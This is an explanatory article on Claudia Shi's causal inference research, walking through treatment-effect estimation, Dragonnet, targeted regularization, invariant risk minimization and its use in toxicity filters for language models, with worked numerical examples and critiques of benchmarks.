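# Claudia Shi's causal inference research and its use in AI alignment

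## Claudia Shi's work and the problem of estimating causal effects

Claudia Shi is a machine learning researcher whose earlier papers deal with causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, such as whether a drug cures a disease, often from data collected for other purposes. Many of the later papers deal with large language models. Shi took a PhD in computer science at Columbia University under David Blei, whose main field is probabilistic modelling, and Columbia published the thesis in October 2025. As a doctoral student, Shi also worked with FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. According to its profile page from that time, *Claudia Shi*, Shi was broadly interested in applying "insights from the causality and machine learning literature" to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and was working on making language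 models truthful and honest. According to Shi's website in July 2026, Shi was a research scientist in New York at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory.

Shi's thesis, *Methods for Measurement and Inference in Large-scale Systems* (Shi, 2025), is the closest thing to an overview in Shi's own words. It describes "two distinct threads". One estimates the effect of a public policy on a large population by synthetic control, which uses a weighted combination of other places' outcomes to estimate what would have happened without the policy. The other measures what language models have learned, by surveying them from outside and testing claims about small subnetworks inside them. The link given in the abstract is that nobody can directly observe the quantity of interest in either thread. This link is fairly loose, and the thesis has no chapter on either of the two earliest papers listed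 below. Any closer link between the work on treatment effects and the work on alignment has to come from the papers themselves.

Almost all of the papers are joint work. Blei co-authored nine of the eleven below, and his curriculum vitae (Blei, 2026) gives their venues.

- 2019: Shi, Blei and Veitch, in *Adapting Neural Networks for the Estimation of Treatment Effects*, introduced Dragonnet, a neural network for estimating causal effects.
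- 2020: Shi, Veitch and Blei (2020), in *Invariant Representation Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation*, used data from several sources to decide which information an analysis should take into account. The conference version followed in 2021.
- 2022: Shi, Sridhar, Misra and Blei, in *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods*, asked when the weighted combination is justified.
- 2023: Zheng, Shi and colleagues, in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, took the idea of the 2020 paper to filters for toxic text.
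- 2023: Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, surveyed the moral choices of 28 language models.
- 2023: Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, used knowledge of causal structure to write extra training examples, so that text classifiers would rely less on spurious correlations (associations that help in training and fail when the data source changes).
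- 2023: Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey with 32 authors of whom Shi is the third, catalogued the flaws of the method that trains language models on people's judgements of their answers.
- 2024: Nazaret, Shi and Blei (2024), in *On the Misspecification of Linear Assumptions in Synthetic Control*, studied the error that arises when the weighted combination is not justified.
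- 2024: Yin, Shi, Wang and Blei, in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*, estimated a range for one person's treatment effect when the data may lack an important variable.
- 2024: Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built statistical tests for circuits, small parts of a network's computation said to carry out one task. Shi's invited talk of the same title was part of a workshop that December called "Causality and Large Models".
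- 2025: Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025), in *OpenApps*, tested AI agents that operate apps by clicking and typing. Shi is a secondary contributor.

Ullrich and colleagues presented the last of these at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They built six simple apps whose look and content a researcher can change, then gave seven agents fifteen easy tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs. The average success rate of one small model, Kimi-VL-3B, ranged from 63% in one version of the apps to 4% in another. Because the researchers set the version and kept the tasks the same, they can attribute the difference to the version. People who study medical records seldom have this control, because a doctor has already decided who gets the drug, usually for a reason.

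### A drug that seems to do harm

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, 100 of them severely ill and 100 mildly ill. Some took a drug and some did not. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

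Among both severe and mild patients, the recovery rate was 10 percentage points higher with the drug than without it. Across all patients, however, 58% of the treated recovered compared with 72% of the untreated, which makes the drug look harmful. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The distortion arises because doctors gave the drug mostly to severe patients, who recover less often with or without it. Severity is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences both who is treated and the outcome. The treated group had 80 severe and 20 mild patients. At the untreated recovery rates, 48% of them would have recovered without the drug (32 severe and 16 mild), compared with 72% of the untreated group, which had the opposite mix. The drug reduced this 24-point gap by 10 points, leaving the 14-point gap seen in the raw comparison.

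The remedy is to adjust for severity by comparing treated with untreated patients inside each severity group, then averaging the differences according to each group's share of the whole population. Half the patients have severe cases and half have mild ones, and the difference is 10 points in both groups, so the average is also 10 points. This is the average treatment effect, the difference between the mean outcome if everyone were treated and the mean outcome if no one were. Here, 70% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug, and 60% would if no one did.

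In the Dragonnet paper Shi and colleagues write the average treatment effect in a notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

Y is the outcome, T is 1 for the treated and 0 for the untreated, E stands for an average, and "do" marks an intervention. E[Y | T = 1] is the average outcome among people who happened to take the drug, which is 58% in the example and can be counted directly from the data. E[Y | do(T = 1)] is the average outcome if every patient were given the drug, a hypothetical case in which the figure is 70%. For the untreated, E[Y | T = 0] is 72% and E[Y | do(T = 0)] is 60%.

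Adjustment gets from the records to the hospital that never existed. Write X for the covariates, meaning any recorded variables other than the treatment and the outcome; here severity is the only one. Under conditions that come up below, the average treatment effect equals

E[ E[Y | X, T = 1] − E[Y | X, T = 0] ]

and no "do" is left in it. The inner part is the difference within each kind of patient, and the outer average runs over all patients. To compute it, an analyst needs an outcome model, which predicts the outcome from the treatment and the covariates. In the example the outcome model is only the four percentages in the first two rows of the table. With hundreds of covariates hardly any two patients are alike, and the analyst has to fit a model that can generalise from one patient to another. Neural networks are a natural candidate for that job.

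In the 2020 paper, Shi and colleagues estimate the effect on the treated, which averages only over people who received the treatment, while the average treatment effect averages over everyone. The two are equal in the table because the drug helps severe and mild patients equally. If it had helped severe patients by 20 points and mild patients not at all, the average treatment effect would still be 10 points, but the effect on the treated would be 16, because four in five of the treated patients are severe. An analyst has to choose the estimand, the quantity to measure, before choosing a way to estimate it.

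### Propensity scores and overlap

The analyst can also get the same answer from the doctors' decisions about whom to treat. The propensity score is the probability that a patient is treated, given their covariates. Here it is 0.8 for a severe patient and 0.2 for a mild one. Only one in five mild patients got the drug, so each one who did also represents four who did not, and the analyst counts each treated mild patient five times (1 divided by 0.2). Each treated severe patient counts 1.25 times (1 divided by 0.8). The 18 mild and 40 severe recoveries among the treated then become 90 and 50, or 140 out of 200, which is the 70% from before. Weighting each untreated patient by 1 over the probability of going without the drug gives 60%.

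Both approaches depend on overlap, the condition that every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. If the doctors had given the drug to all 100 severe patients, there would be no untreated severe patients in the records, and no way to calculate from them how severe patients fare without the drug. Even if the doctors had treated only 99, the estimated recovery rate without the drug would be either 100% or 0%, depending on whether the one untreated patient recovered or died.

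Recording more about each patient can make estimates of a treatment's effect less stable. Some covariates, possibly including the name of the prescribing doctor, predict the treatment but have no bearing on the outcome, and enough of them together can predict treatment almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues point out that overlap then appears to fail, which makes the estimates unstable, even when the covariates that matter overlap well.

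### Hidden confounders and bad controls

The adjustment formula is valid only if the covariates include every confounder. Dragonnet relies on this assumption, which its paper calls the "no hidden confounding" setting, and so does the 2020 method. The data cannot confirm it. To see why, suppose the drug in the table has no effect, and that patients differ in general fitness, which nobody recorded. Fit patients recover 60% of the time if their illness is severe and always if it is mild. Frail patients recover 20% of the time if it is severe and 60% if it is mild. Suppose also that, at each level of severity, three quarters of the treated patients are fit but only half of the untreated are. Of the 80 treated severe patients, 60 are fit and 36 of those recover, while 20 are frail and 4 of those recover. The total is 40, as in the table, and the other three cells also match.

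A useless drug and a drug worth 10 points have thus left identical records. Neither further analysis of those records nor a larger sample of the same kind could tell the two apart. Researchers have to use outside knowledge of how the doctors made their decisions to argue that fitness played no part. Or they can ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result, which is the question addressed by sensitivity analysis and by the 2024 paper led by Yin.

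Adjusting for every recorded covariate is the obvious defence against hidden confounders, but it can also introduce bias, which is the subject of the 2020 paper. Shi and colleagues imagine a study that uses health records from many hospitals to find out whether sleeping pills cause lung disease. One of the thousands of covariates is a health condition caused by lung disease. This condition is a bad control, meaning that adjusting for it biases the estimate.

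In the drug example, suppose half of the patients who fail to recover develop some complication, and nobody else does. An analyst adjusts for the complication as well as for severity. Among patients with the complication, the analyst finds no difference between treated and untreated patients, because none of them recovered. Among patients without it, the estimated benefit shrinks to between 6 and 10 points, because the comparison leaves out many of the failures the drug would have prevented. The overall estimate falls from 10 points to about 6. If every patient who failed to recover had the complication, it would fall to zero.

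A careful analyst would leave the complication out if they knew what kind of variable it was. An expert could identify it by drawing a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, but few experts could draw one with thousands of nodes. The analyst could instead keep only covariates recorded before treatment. This excludes consequences of the outcome, but it keeps covariates that predict only treatment, which can bring back the problem with overlap. Shi and colleagues cite these two difficulties as reasons to use a method that learns from the data which covariates to keep.

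### Identification and estimation

Hidden confounders and bad controls are problems of identification, which concerns whether a causal effect could be determined from the data even with an unlimited sample. Estimation concerns how accurately the effect can be calculated from a finite sample. In the example, the adjusted effect is 10 points, but only 20 severe patients went untreated, and the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 7 points. With 20,000 patients in the same proportions, it would be about 0.7. The larger sample would improve the precision of the raw comparison just as much, but the result would still be a harm of 14 points that does not exist.

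Shi's first two papers divide along this line. Shi and colleagues place Dragonnet among the methods that assume identification and try to improve estimates from finite samples. The 2020 method is for cases where identification is in doubt because some covariates may be bad controls and nobody knows which, though it still assumes that the records contain every confounder. The two can also be combined. The 2020 method sets the training objective for a model that predicts the outcome, and Dragonnet is one of three such models that Shi and colleagues tried.

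## Dragonnet, a neural network for estimating treatment effects

To estimate a treatment effect with neural networks, an analyst usually trains a network to predict outcomes, and perhaps also the chance of treatment, then puts those predictions into a formula for the effect. Most research on neural networks aims at better predictions, but here a prediction is only useful if it improves the final estimate. In the 2019 paper, Shi and colleagues asked how to adapt the network's design and training to that goal. They proposed a new architecture, Dragonnet, and an extra term in the training objective, targeted regularization. An analyst can use either alone.

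### Adjusting for the propensity score

Dragonnet relies on a theorem that the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin published in 1983. Write g(X) for the propensity score. If adjusting for all the covariates gives the average treatment effect, then adjusting for the propensity score alone gives it too:

average treatment effect = E[ E[Y | g(X), T = 1] − E[Y | g(X), T = 0] ]

This works because treated and untreated patients with the same propensity score have the same mix of covariates, apart from chance differences. In the drug example, suppose the hospital also recorded age, and older patients recover less often, but the doctors ignored age when deciding whom to treat. Severe patients then have a score of 0.8 whatever their age, and the treated and untreated patients among them have a similar mix of ages.

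The analyst can therefore leave age out. An outcome model that includes age has more to learn from the same number of patients, and some of its errors end up in the estimate. Shi and colleagues regard such covariates as noise for adjustment. They want the model to predict the outcome only from information that also predicts treatment, even if this makes its predictions worse.

They acknowledge that this advice has limits. In a randomized trial, the covariates affect only the outcome, but adjusting for them can make the estimate more precise because they account for some of the variation in outcomes. The same may be true of a small observational study with highly variable outcomes.

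### Three heads on shared layers

One way to apply the theorem is to train a network to predict treatment, remove its last layer (the head), freeze the rest, and train a new outcome model on top. Shi and colleagues also built this version and named it NEDnet, in reference to the removed head. Any error in the treatment model passes into the outcome model, which cannot correct it.

Dragonnet learns to predict outcomes and propensity scores at the same time. Shared layers of 200 units each turn the covariates into a list of numbers called a representation, which three heads take as input. Two of the heads, each with two hidden layers of 100 units, predict the outcome with treatment and the outcome without it. The third predicts the propensity score by taking a weighted sum of the numbers and mapping the result to the range from 0 to 1. This head is deliberately simple, so the shared layers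 have to do most of the computation for the propensity score.

Training minimizes a joint loss:

average of { [Q(t, x) − y]² + α · CrossEntropy(g(x), t) }

Q(t, x) is the prediction from the outcome head that matches the treatment the patient received, and y is the actual outcome. The cross-entropy is large when the network gave a low probability to the treatment received. The constant α, which was 1 in the experiments, balances the two tasks. After training, the analyst runs every patient through both outcome heads and averages the differences between the two predictions. The treatment head affects this estimate only by shaping the shared layers during training. Without that head, the network is essentially TARNET, an earlier design by Shalit, Johansson and Sontag, which served as the main baseline.

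The theorem applies to the exact propensity score, but the shared layers learn an approximation that the outcome heads must also use. If these layers lose some of the information about a confounder, the estimate is biased even though the records contain every confounder. In *Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects via Sufficient Representation Learning* (2024), Pengfei Shi, Zhong and colleagues object that Dragonnet and similar methods never check for this. Their network adds training terms that encourage the predicted outcomes, given the representation, to follow the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups.

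### Targeted regularization

The second change comes from statistical theory on how to get the most out of a finite sample. Write ψ for the estimated effect. The theory recommends estimates that satisfy the efficient estimating equation:

average of { Q(1, x) − Q(0, x) + H · [y − Q(t, x)] − ψ } = 0, where H = t/g(x) − (1 − t)/(1 − g(x))

The difference Q(1, x) − Q(0, x) is the outcome model's estimate of the effect. The next term corrects it using the model's errors. H is the propensity weight from the drug example, with a minus sign for untreated patients. It gives more weight to errors on patients who received an unlikely treatment. If the models of outcome and treatment both approach the truth as the sample grows, an estimate that satisfies the equation has the lowest possible variance in large samples.

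Solving the equation for ψ gives an unstable estimate because it requires dividing by g(x). A treated patient with a propensity of 0.8 has a weight of 1.25, while one with a propensity of 0.01 has a weight of 100. In a study of 200 people, whether that second patient recovers moves the estimate by 50 percentage points. If the network outputs 0.005 instead of 0.01, the weight doubles to 200, while an error of the same size at 0.8 barely changes it. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, this estimator consistently did worse than averaging the outcome model's predicted differences.

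Targeted regularization reaches the same equation through training. It adds one number, ε, to the model and defines a corrected prediction:

Q̃(t, x) = Q(t, x) + ε · [t/g(x) − (1 − t)/(1 − g(x))]

The training loss gains the term β · average of [y − Q̃(t, x)]², where β is another constant that was 1 in the experiments. Training then minimizes the loss over ε as well as over the network's weights. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to ε is zero, and since ε appears only in the new term, this means

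−2β · average of { H · [y − Q̃(t, x)] } = 0

This is the correction term of the estimating equation, with Q̃ in place of Q, and it equals zero. If the analyst sets ψ to the average of Q̃(1, x) − Q̃(0, x), the remaining terms also cancel, so the estimate satisfies the equation.

The drug example shows the correction at work. Suppose a careless outcome model ignores severity and predicts a 58% chance of recovery for every treated patient and 72% for every untreated one. Its estimate is a harm of 14 points. The propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 are correct, and with them the best value of ε is 0.0384. The corrected predictions for severe patients are 62.8% with the drug and 52.8% without it, and for mild patients 77.2% and 67.2%. All four are wrong, but the difference is 10 points in both groups, which is the true effect. (The outcome model stays fixed here while ε adjusts. This is how an older method,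 targeted minimum loss estimation or TMLE, works. Targeted regularization adjusts the whole network along with ε.)

This property, called double robustness, means that the estimate approaches the truth in large samples if either the outcome model or the propensity model does. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2021), in *RieszNet and ForestRiesz*, show that the bias depends on the error in the outcome model multiplied by the error in the weights, so it disappears when either error is zero. Double robustness gives no such guarantee if both models are wrong, and it does not help with hidden confounders. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026), which adapts Dragonnet to marketing campaigns with many products, therefore treats the correction as a training aid and not as a substitute for the identification assumptions.

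Targeted regularization in its original form may not guarantee double robustness. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2021) point out in *VCNet and Functional Targeted Regularization For Learning Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* that with a fixed β, the guarantee can fail when the outcome model is wrong, because the new term contains g(x) and training can therefore distort the propensities to make up for poor outcome predictions. They let β shrink towards zero as the sample grows, and prove that this restores the guarantee under mild conditions.

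### Results on simulated outcomes

The true effect is unknown in real data, so Shi and colleagues used semi-synthetic data, with real covariates and simulated outcomes. The usual benchmark, IHDP, comes from a randomized trial of home visits and specialist care for premature infants with low birth weight. To imitate an observational study, its creator, Jennifer Hill, removed a non-random part of the treated group, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated infants. Over 1,000 simulations of their outcomes, TARNET's average error was 0.13. Either change alone reduced it to 0.12, and both together reduced it to 0.11.

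These differences are small compared with the average effect on treated infants, which is 4 in the simulation. They are also smaller than the gain from a better implementation of the baseline, TARNET. On the data used to fit the model, TARNET's published error was 0.26, the error of Shi and colleagues' version of TARNET was 0.16, and Dragonnet's was 0.14. Shi and colleagues cautioned that IHDP is too small and limited to support firm conclusions.

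Their larger test used data from a 2018 competition at the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC), built on linked records of births and infant deaths. They drew three datasets of 5,000 or 10,000 records from each of 63 simulation settings, and kept 101 of the 189. The average error on these was 1.45 for TARNET, 1.40 for TARNET with targeted regularization, 0.55 for Dragonnet and 0.35 for Dragonnet with targeted regularization.

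Some evidence suggests that Dragonnet improves the estimates for the reason its designers gave. It predicted outcomes on held-out data worse than TARNET but estimated effects better. Its advantage was slight where most of the covariates' influence on the outcome came from confounders, and it grew with the number of covariates that affect only the outcome. The advantage also shrank as the sample grew, which would be expected if the benefit comes from having less to learn. Training everything together also mattered, since NEDnet, which learns the tasks one after the other, had an error of 1.49 on the competition data.

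### Where the gains come from

Dragonnet with targeted regularization beat TARNET in only 46% of the 101 datasets. It reduced the error by an average of 2.37 in those datasets and increased it by an average of only 0.01 where it did worse. Without targeted regularization, Dragonnet beat TARNET in 63% of datasets, but by a smaller average margin.

An appendix table splits the datasets by whether TARNET's error was below 1. Where it was, TARNET and the full method both had an average error of 0.03. In the other datasets, TARNET's error averaged 28.52 and the full method's 6.50. TARNET's overall average was 1.45, so this second group can contain only about five datasets. Nearly all of the improvement from 1.45 to 0.35 therefore comes from those few datasets, where TARNET failed badly and the full method still had large errors. This helps an analyst who wants protection against very large errors,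 but it is weak evidence that the method improves ordinary estimates.

The choice of datasets matters too. Shi and colleagues dropped every dataset in which Dragonnet could predict treatment with more than 90% accuracy, because such accuracy is a sign of poor overlap, which the method was not meant to handle. That rule removed 88 of the 189. Within the remaining datasets, they left out patients whose estimated propensity was below 0.01 or above 0.99. Another appendix table gives the average errors under stricter trimming:

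| Propensities kept | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.03 to 0.97 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARNET | 1.45 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| TARNET with targeted regularization | 1.40 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Dragonnet | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Dragonnet with targeted regularization | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

At the strictest trimming level the ranking reverses, and both versions of TARNET have lower error than both versions of Dragonnet. TARNET's error falls by more than two thirds as the trimming gets stricter, so most of that error depended on patients with extreme propensities. The full method with the lightest trimming still has the lowest error in the table, and it keeps more patients. Trimming changes the estimand, because the result describes only the patients who remain.

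Marco van Veen's bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Treatment Effect Estimation of the DragonNet under Overlap Violations* (2022), tested Dragonnet on the kind of data that the 2019 experiments left out. In simulations of 1,000 patients, van Veen lowered the propensity for part of the population from 0.5 to as little as 0.001. Dragonnet did better than TARNET when 10% or 25% of patients had the lowered propensity. When half of them did and the propensity fell below 0.1, Dragonnet's error rose sharply and TARNET did better. Trimming helped, but not enough to close the gap.

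Van Veen attributes the problem to the division by g(x) in targeted regularization, and found very large values of H in an IHDP sample with poor overlap. This explanation is plausible because the final estimate contains ε · [1/g(x) + 1/(1 − g(x))], which training limits only as long as ε stays small. But the thesis includes no test of Dragonnet without targeted regularization, so the treatment head may also contribute to the problem.

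### Later methods and benchmarks

RieszNet, introduced by Chernozhukov and colleagues, keeps Dragonnet's shared layers and correction but learns the weight H directly. It minimizes the average of H(t, x)² − 2[H(1, x) − H(0, x)], which is lowest at the true weights. This avoids dividing by an estimated propensity, and the same approach works for other estimands, such as the effect of a small change in price. On 1,000 IHDP simulations, RieszNet had an error of 0.110, compared with 0.146 for Dragonnet. But Shi and colleagues reported an error of 0.11 for Dragonnet when they used all the data, so RieszNet's lead depends on which Dragonnet result is used.

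The RieszNet experiments support joint training. With separate networks for the outcome and the weights, the typical error rose from 0.147 to 0.411. When the correction was applied after training instead of during it, the error was 0.182. The two groups disagree about whether to split the data, fitting the models on one part and estimating the effect on another. Shi and colleagues found that splitting made Dragonnet's estimates considerably worse, while Chernozhukov and colleagues found that it made the confidence intervals of their random-forest method more reliable.

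A more basic objection to all comparisons on IHDP is that the simulation's design can favor some methods over others. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, examined why TARNET beats causal forests, a tree-based method, by so much on this benchmark. In the simulation, the outcomes with and without treatment depend on the same weighted sum of covariates, exponentially for untreated infants and linearly for treated ones, so a network with shared layers can learn that sum once and use it to predict both outcomes. The standard deviation of individual effects also ranges from 0.04 to 51.51 across 100 simulations, so a few extreme runs dominate the average error. When they altered the simulation to make the effect linear, causal forests did best throughout.

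Curth and van der Schaar studied effects for individual patients and did not test Dragonnet. However, Dragonnet has the same shared layers as TARNET, so IHDP probably favours both over tree-based methods. This problem affects the comparison between the two networks less. Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021) extended the critique in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, arguing that semi-synthetic benchmarks can systematically favour some algorithms and need not resemble real data. Researchers still use IHDP. *B-SLIM* (2026), for example, uses 100 IHDP datasets with the same infants and treatments. Only the outcomes change, so running more of these simulations cannot show how well a method works with a different pattern of treatment.

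Yu and Sun (2025), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, tested 16 models of individual treatment effects on 43,200 datasets. In 62% of cases, the model had a larger error than one that always predicts no effect. Shi, Blei and Veitch designed Dragonnet to estimate average effects, which are easier to estimate than individual ones, but many later papers use it for individual effects as well.

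Other researchers have extended Dragonnet to new kinds of data. Nie and colleagues' VCNet handles treatments that come in doses by letting the weights of the outcome head vary smoothly with the dose. Their experiments also provide independent support for targeted regularization, which reduced the error of an adapted Dragonnet on all three of their datasets, in one case from 0.350 to 0.208. In *Targeted Regularization for Causal Effect Estimation with Exponential Dispersion Family Outcomes* (2025), Dragonnet did poorly on outcomes that do not follow a bell curve, such as yes-or-no outcomes, because its squared-error loss does not suit them. A version with a suitable loss did better, but still did worse than a network without any targeted regularization, which suggests that targeted regularization can do harm when it is mismatched to the outcome.

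Some recent work returns to correcting the model after training. *Targeted Deep Architectures* (2025) trains a Dragonnet and then adjusts only its outcome heads. One version adjusts just the last layer of each head, which has about 65 weights. *Targeted Deep Survival Contrasts* (2026) applies the same idea to survival times.

Dragonnet remains a common baseline, and both *Stochastic Neural Networks for Causal Inference with Missing Confounders* (2026) and *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Effect on CVR with Targeted Regularization* (2026) compare new methods with it. In *Composable Causality* (2026), the simpler TARNET had the lowest error of four estimators of individual effects on simulated data. Treatment in that benchmark was random, though, so a treatment head like Dragonnet's would have had nothing useful to learn.

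## Invariant representations, from medical records to toxicity filters

Nearly invariant causal estimation (NICE), which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2020, does not require all the recorded covariates to be safe to adjust for, unlike Dragonnet. In their example of sleeping pills and lung disease, the data come from hospitals that serve different patients and prescribe differently, but lung disease has the same causes in all of them. NICE uses the differences between hospitals to identify which information is safe to adjust for.

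### How environments expose a bad control

Each hospital is an environment, meaning a dataset with its own distribution of inputs but the same underlying mechanism for the outcome. Suppose a covariate X is a consequence of the outcome Y:

X = eY + noise

The number e differs between hospitals, perhaps because some test for X more thoroughly. If Y and the noise both have a variance of 1, the best straight-line prediction of Y from X has a slope of e/(e² + 1), which is 0.19 in a hospital where e = 0.2 and 0.40 in one where e = 2. A predictor that relies on X therefore cannot be optimal in both. But the relation between Y and its direct causes is part of the shared mechanism, so it is the same in every hospital.

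Comparing environments gives a reason to drop X only if the slope differs between them. The slope is 0.19 at both e = 0.2 and e = 5, so an analyst with data only from those hospitals would have no reason to drop X.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this idea into a training objective for prediction. They imagine a network that learns to tell cows from camels by the landscape, because most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that ordinary training pools the data and minimizes the average error, so the model uses every correlation in it.

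A numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how heavily an accurate predictor can rely on a variable that does not cause the outcome. In the example, one variable causes Y and another is a consequence of Y. The most accurate predictor gives the consequence a weight of 0.91 and the cause 0.09 in one training environment, and 0.95 and 0.05 in the other. More data of the same kind would not change these weights.

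Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the inputs on which the same final predictor is optimal in every environment. This is hard to compute, because each environment adds an optimization problem inside the main one. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the requirement with a penalty:

minimize over Φ: the sum over environments of { R_e(Φ) + λ · [dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1]² }

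Φ is a network that outputs a prediction, and R_e is its average error in environment e. The number w multiplies every prediction and stays fixed at 1. The derivative measures how quickly the error in that environment would change if w moved away from 1. If the derivative is not zero, making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error, so the predictor is not optimal in that environment and the penalty grows. The constant λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

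In the example with e = 0.2 and e = 2, pooling equal amounts of data gives a slope of 0.36, which is too steep for the first hospital and too shallow for the second. The derivatives are 0.13 and −0.13, and their squares add up to 0.034. Ignoring X would make both derivatives zero but raise the total squared error from 1.2 to 2. With λ = 10, the penalty is only 0.34, so the sum of error and penalty is still lower when the model uses X. With λ = 100, the penalty is 3.4, and training drops X almost completely. Shi and colleagues used 10 in their linear simulations and 100 in the others, and say they chose such settings arbitrarily.

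### From prediction to treatment effects

NICE trains a predictor Q(T, X) with this objective. For each treated patient, it then takes the difference between the prediction with treatment, Q(1, X), and the prediction without it, Q(0, X). The average of these differences within a hospital is that hospital's estimated effect on the treated.

Shi and colleagues prove that this average equals the true effect under three main conditions. First, the covariates must include all the direct causes of the outcome. Second, they must not include mediators, which are variables on the causal path from the treatment to the outcome. If they do, the method captures only the treatment's direct effect. Third, the predictor must be invariant over all valid environments, including unobserved ones. An environment is valid if it leaves the expected outcome unchanged for any given values of the outcome's direct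 causes. A hospital that diagnosed lung disease more readily than the others could break this rule.

The proof uses the fact that a predictor invariant in every valid environment must carry the same information as the outcome's direct causes. Adjusting for those causes removes confounding, and none of them is a consequence of the outcome. Covariates that predict only treatment are not among them, so overlap is no worse than with the full set of covariates. The method's name includes "nearly" because no finite number of hospitals can establish invariance over all valid environments.

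The experiments used no hospital data, despite the motivating example. In linear simulations with three environments, NICE reduced the bias from bad controls and did not worsen the estimates when there were none. An older method, invariant causal prediction, selects individual covariates instead of learning a representation. It removed bad controls more thoroughly, but it discarded confounders too and gave worse estimates.

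Shi and colleagues ran their main non-linear test on SpeedDating, a dataset from a study of how university students choose partners, and simulated the treatments and outcomes. They made three environments by sorting 6,000 samples by one covariate and cutting the list into thirds. They then added 20 copies of a bad control equal to treatment plus outcome plus noise, with a different amount of noise in each environment. Across twelve settings, the error averaged 0.36 when they adjusted for everything and 0.08 with NICE. Without the bad controls, both methods averaged 0.05.

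The improvement is large, but the problem favours NICE. In the environment with the least noise, subtracting the treatment from the bad control gives the outcome almost exactly, so adjusting for the bad control severely distorts the estimate. The simulation also makes all 20 copies vary across environments, and in the same way. When Shi and colleagues made the environments more alike by mixing their data in a further simulation, NICE removed bad controls less effectively.

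### Objections to invariant risk minimization

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that varies between environments. They prove that, in the linear case, the best solution to the IRM objective ignores the varying features only if there are more environments than varying features. With fewer environments, training can combine the varying features into one whose relation to the label is the same in every observed environment, much like the coincidence at e = 0.2 and e = 5. The resulting predictor satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training error than one that uses only the fixed features. By this result, records with 200 independently varying bad controls would require data from more than 200 hospitals.

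Their result for non-linear models is worse. They construct a predictor that incurs almost no penalty and ignores the varying features on nearly all the training data, but uses them on unfamiliar inputs. In a new environment that differs enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and if the correlation reverses there, it is wrong almost every time. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the objective, but it doesn't show that training will always find it. The same argument applies to several alternatives to IRM, including V-REx, which penalizes differences in error between environments.

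Another weakness of IRMv1 is that its penalty only measures whether rescaling the predictions would improve them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that this simplification can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can perform worse than ordinary training in new environments. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established sufficient conditions for the non-linear case, and rely on experiments by Arjovsky and colleagues suggesting that a few environments may be enough.

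Other researchers have applied the idea to different problems in causal inference. In *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Shah, Ahuja and colleagues split a single dataset into three random groups and applied IRMv1 to cope with poor overlap. Their method beat linear regression on small simulated datasets where the treated and untreated differed greatly. Random groups differ only by chance, and Shah and colleagues do not claim that such splits always work. In *Representation Learning Preserving Ignorability and Covariate Matching for Treatment Effects* (2025), Nanavati, Prasad and Shanmugam also looked for invariance but replaced IRM's penalty, which they considered too restrictive because it requires a linear final predictor.

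### Toxicity filters

*An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applies invariance to language models. Developers can keep a chatbot from producing toxic text by generating several answers and keeping one that a classifier labels non-toxic. They train the classifier on existing text, such as forum comments, but then apply it to whatever the model writes in response to users. Each prompt produces its own distribution of text, so it counts as a separate environment.

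If toxic forum comments tend to contain grammatical errors, the classifier may learn to treat bad grammar as a sign of toxicity. Toxic sentences that a language model writes in perfect grammar would then get past the filter. Zheng and colleagues argue that a good filter should rely only on features whose relation to toxicity is the same in every environment. They cite the NICE paper as an earlier use of invariant learning and state their goal as the IRM objective.

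In the hospital case, the relation between the outcome and the full set of covariates changes across hospitals because some covariates are bad controls. But in the filter paper's model, the chance that a given text is toxic is the same everywhere and only the mix of texts changes, so a perfect classifier could use the whole text. Spurious cues still matter because a real classifier learns from limited data and has to extrapolate to unfamiliar text.

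Zheng and colleagues also used other methods in place of IRMv1. One was V-REx, whose loss is the sum of the errors in each environment plus β times the variance of those errors. The other two, MMD and CORAL, make the classifier's internal features similarly distributed across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned that matching feature distributions can enforce the wrong kind of invariance, because the true causes of an outcome may be more common in some environments than others.

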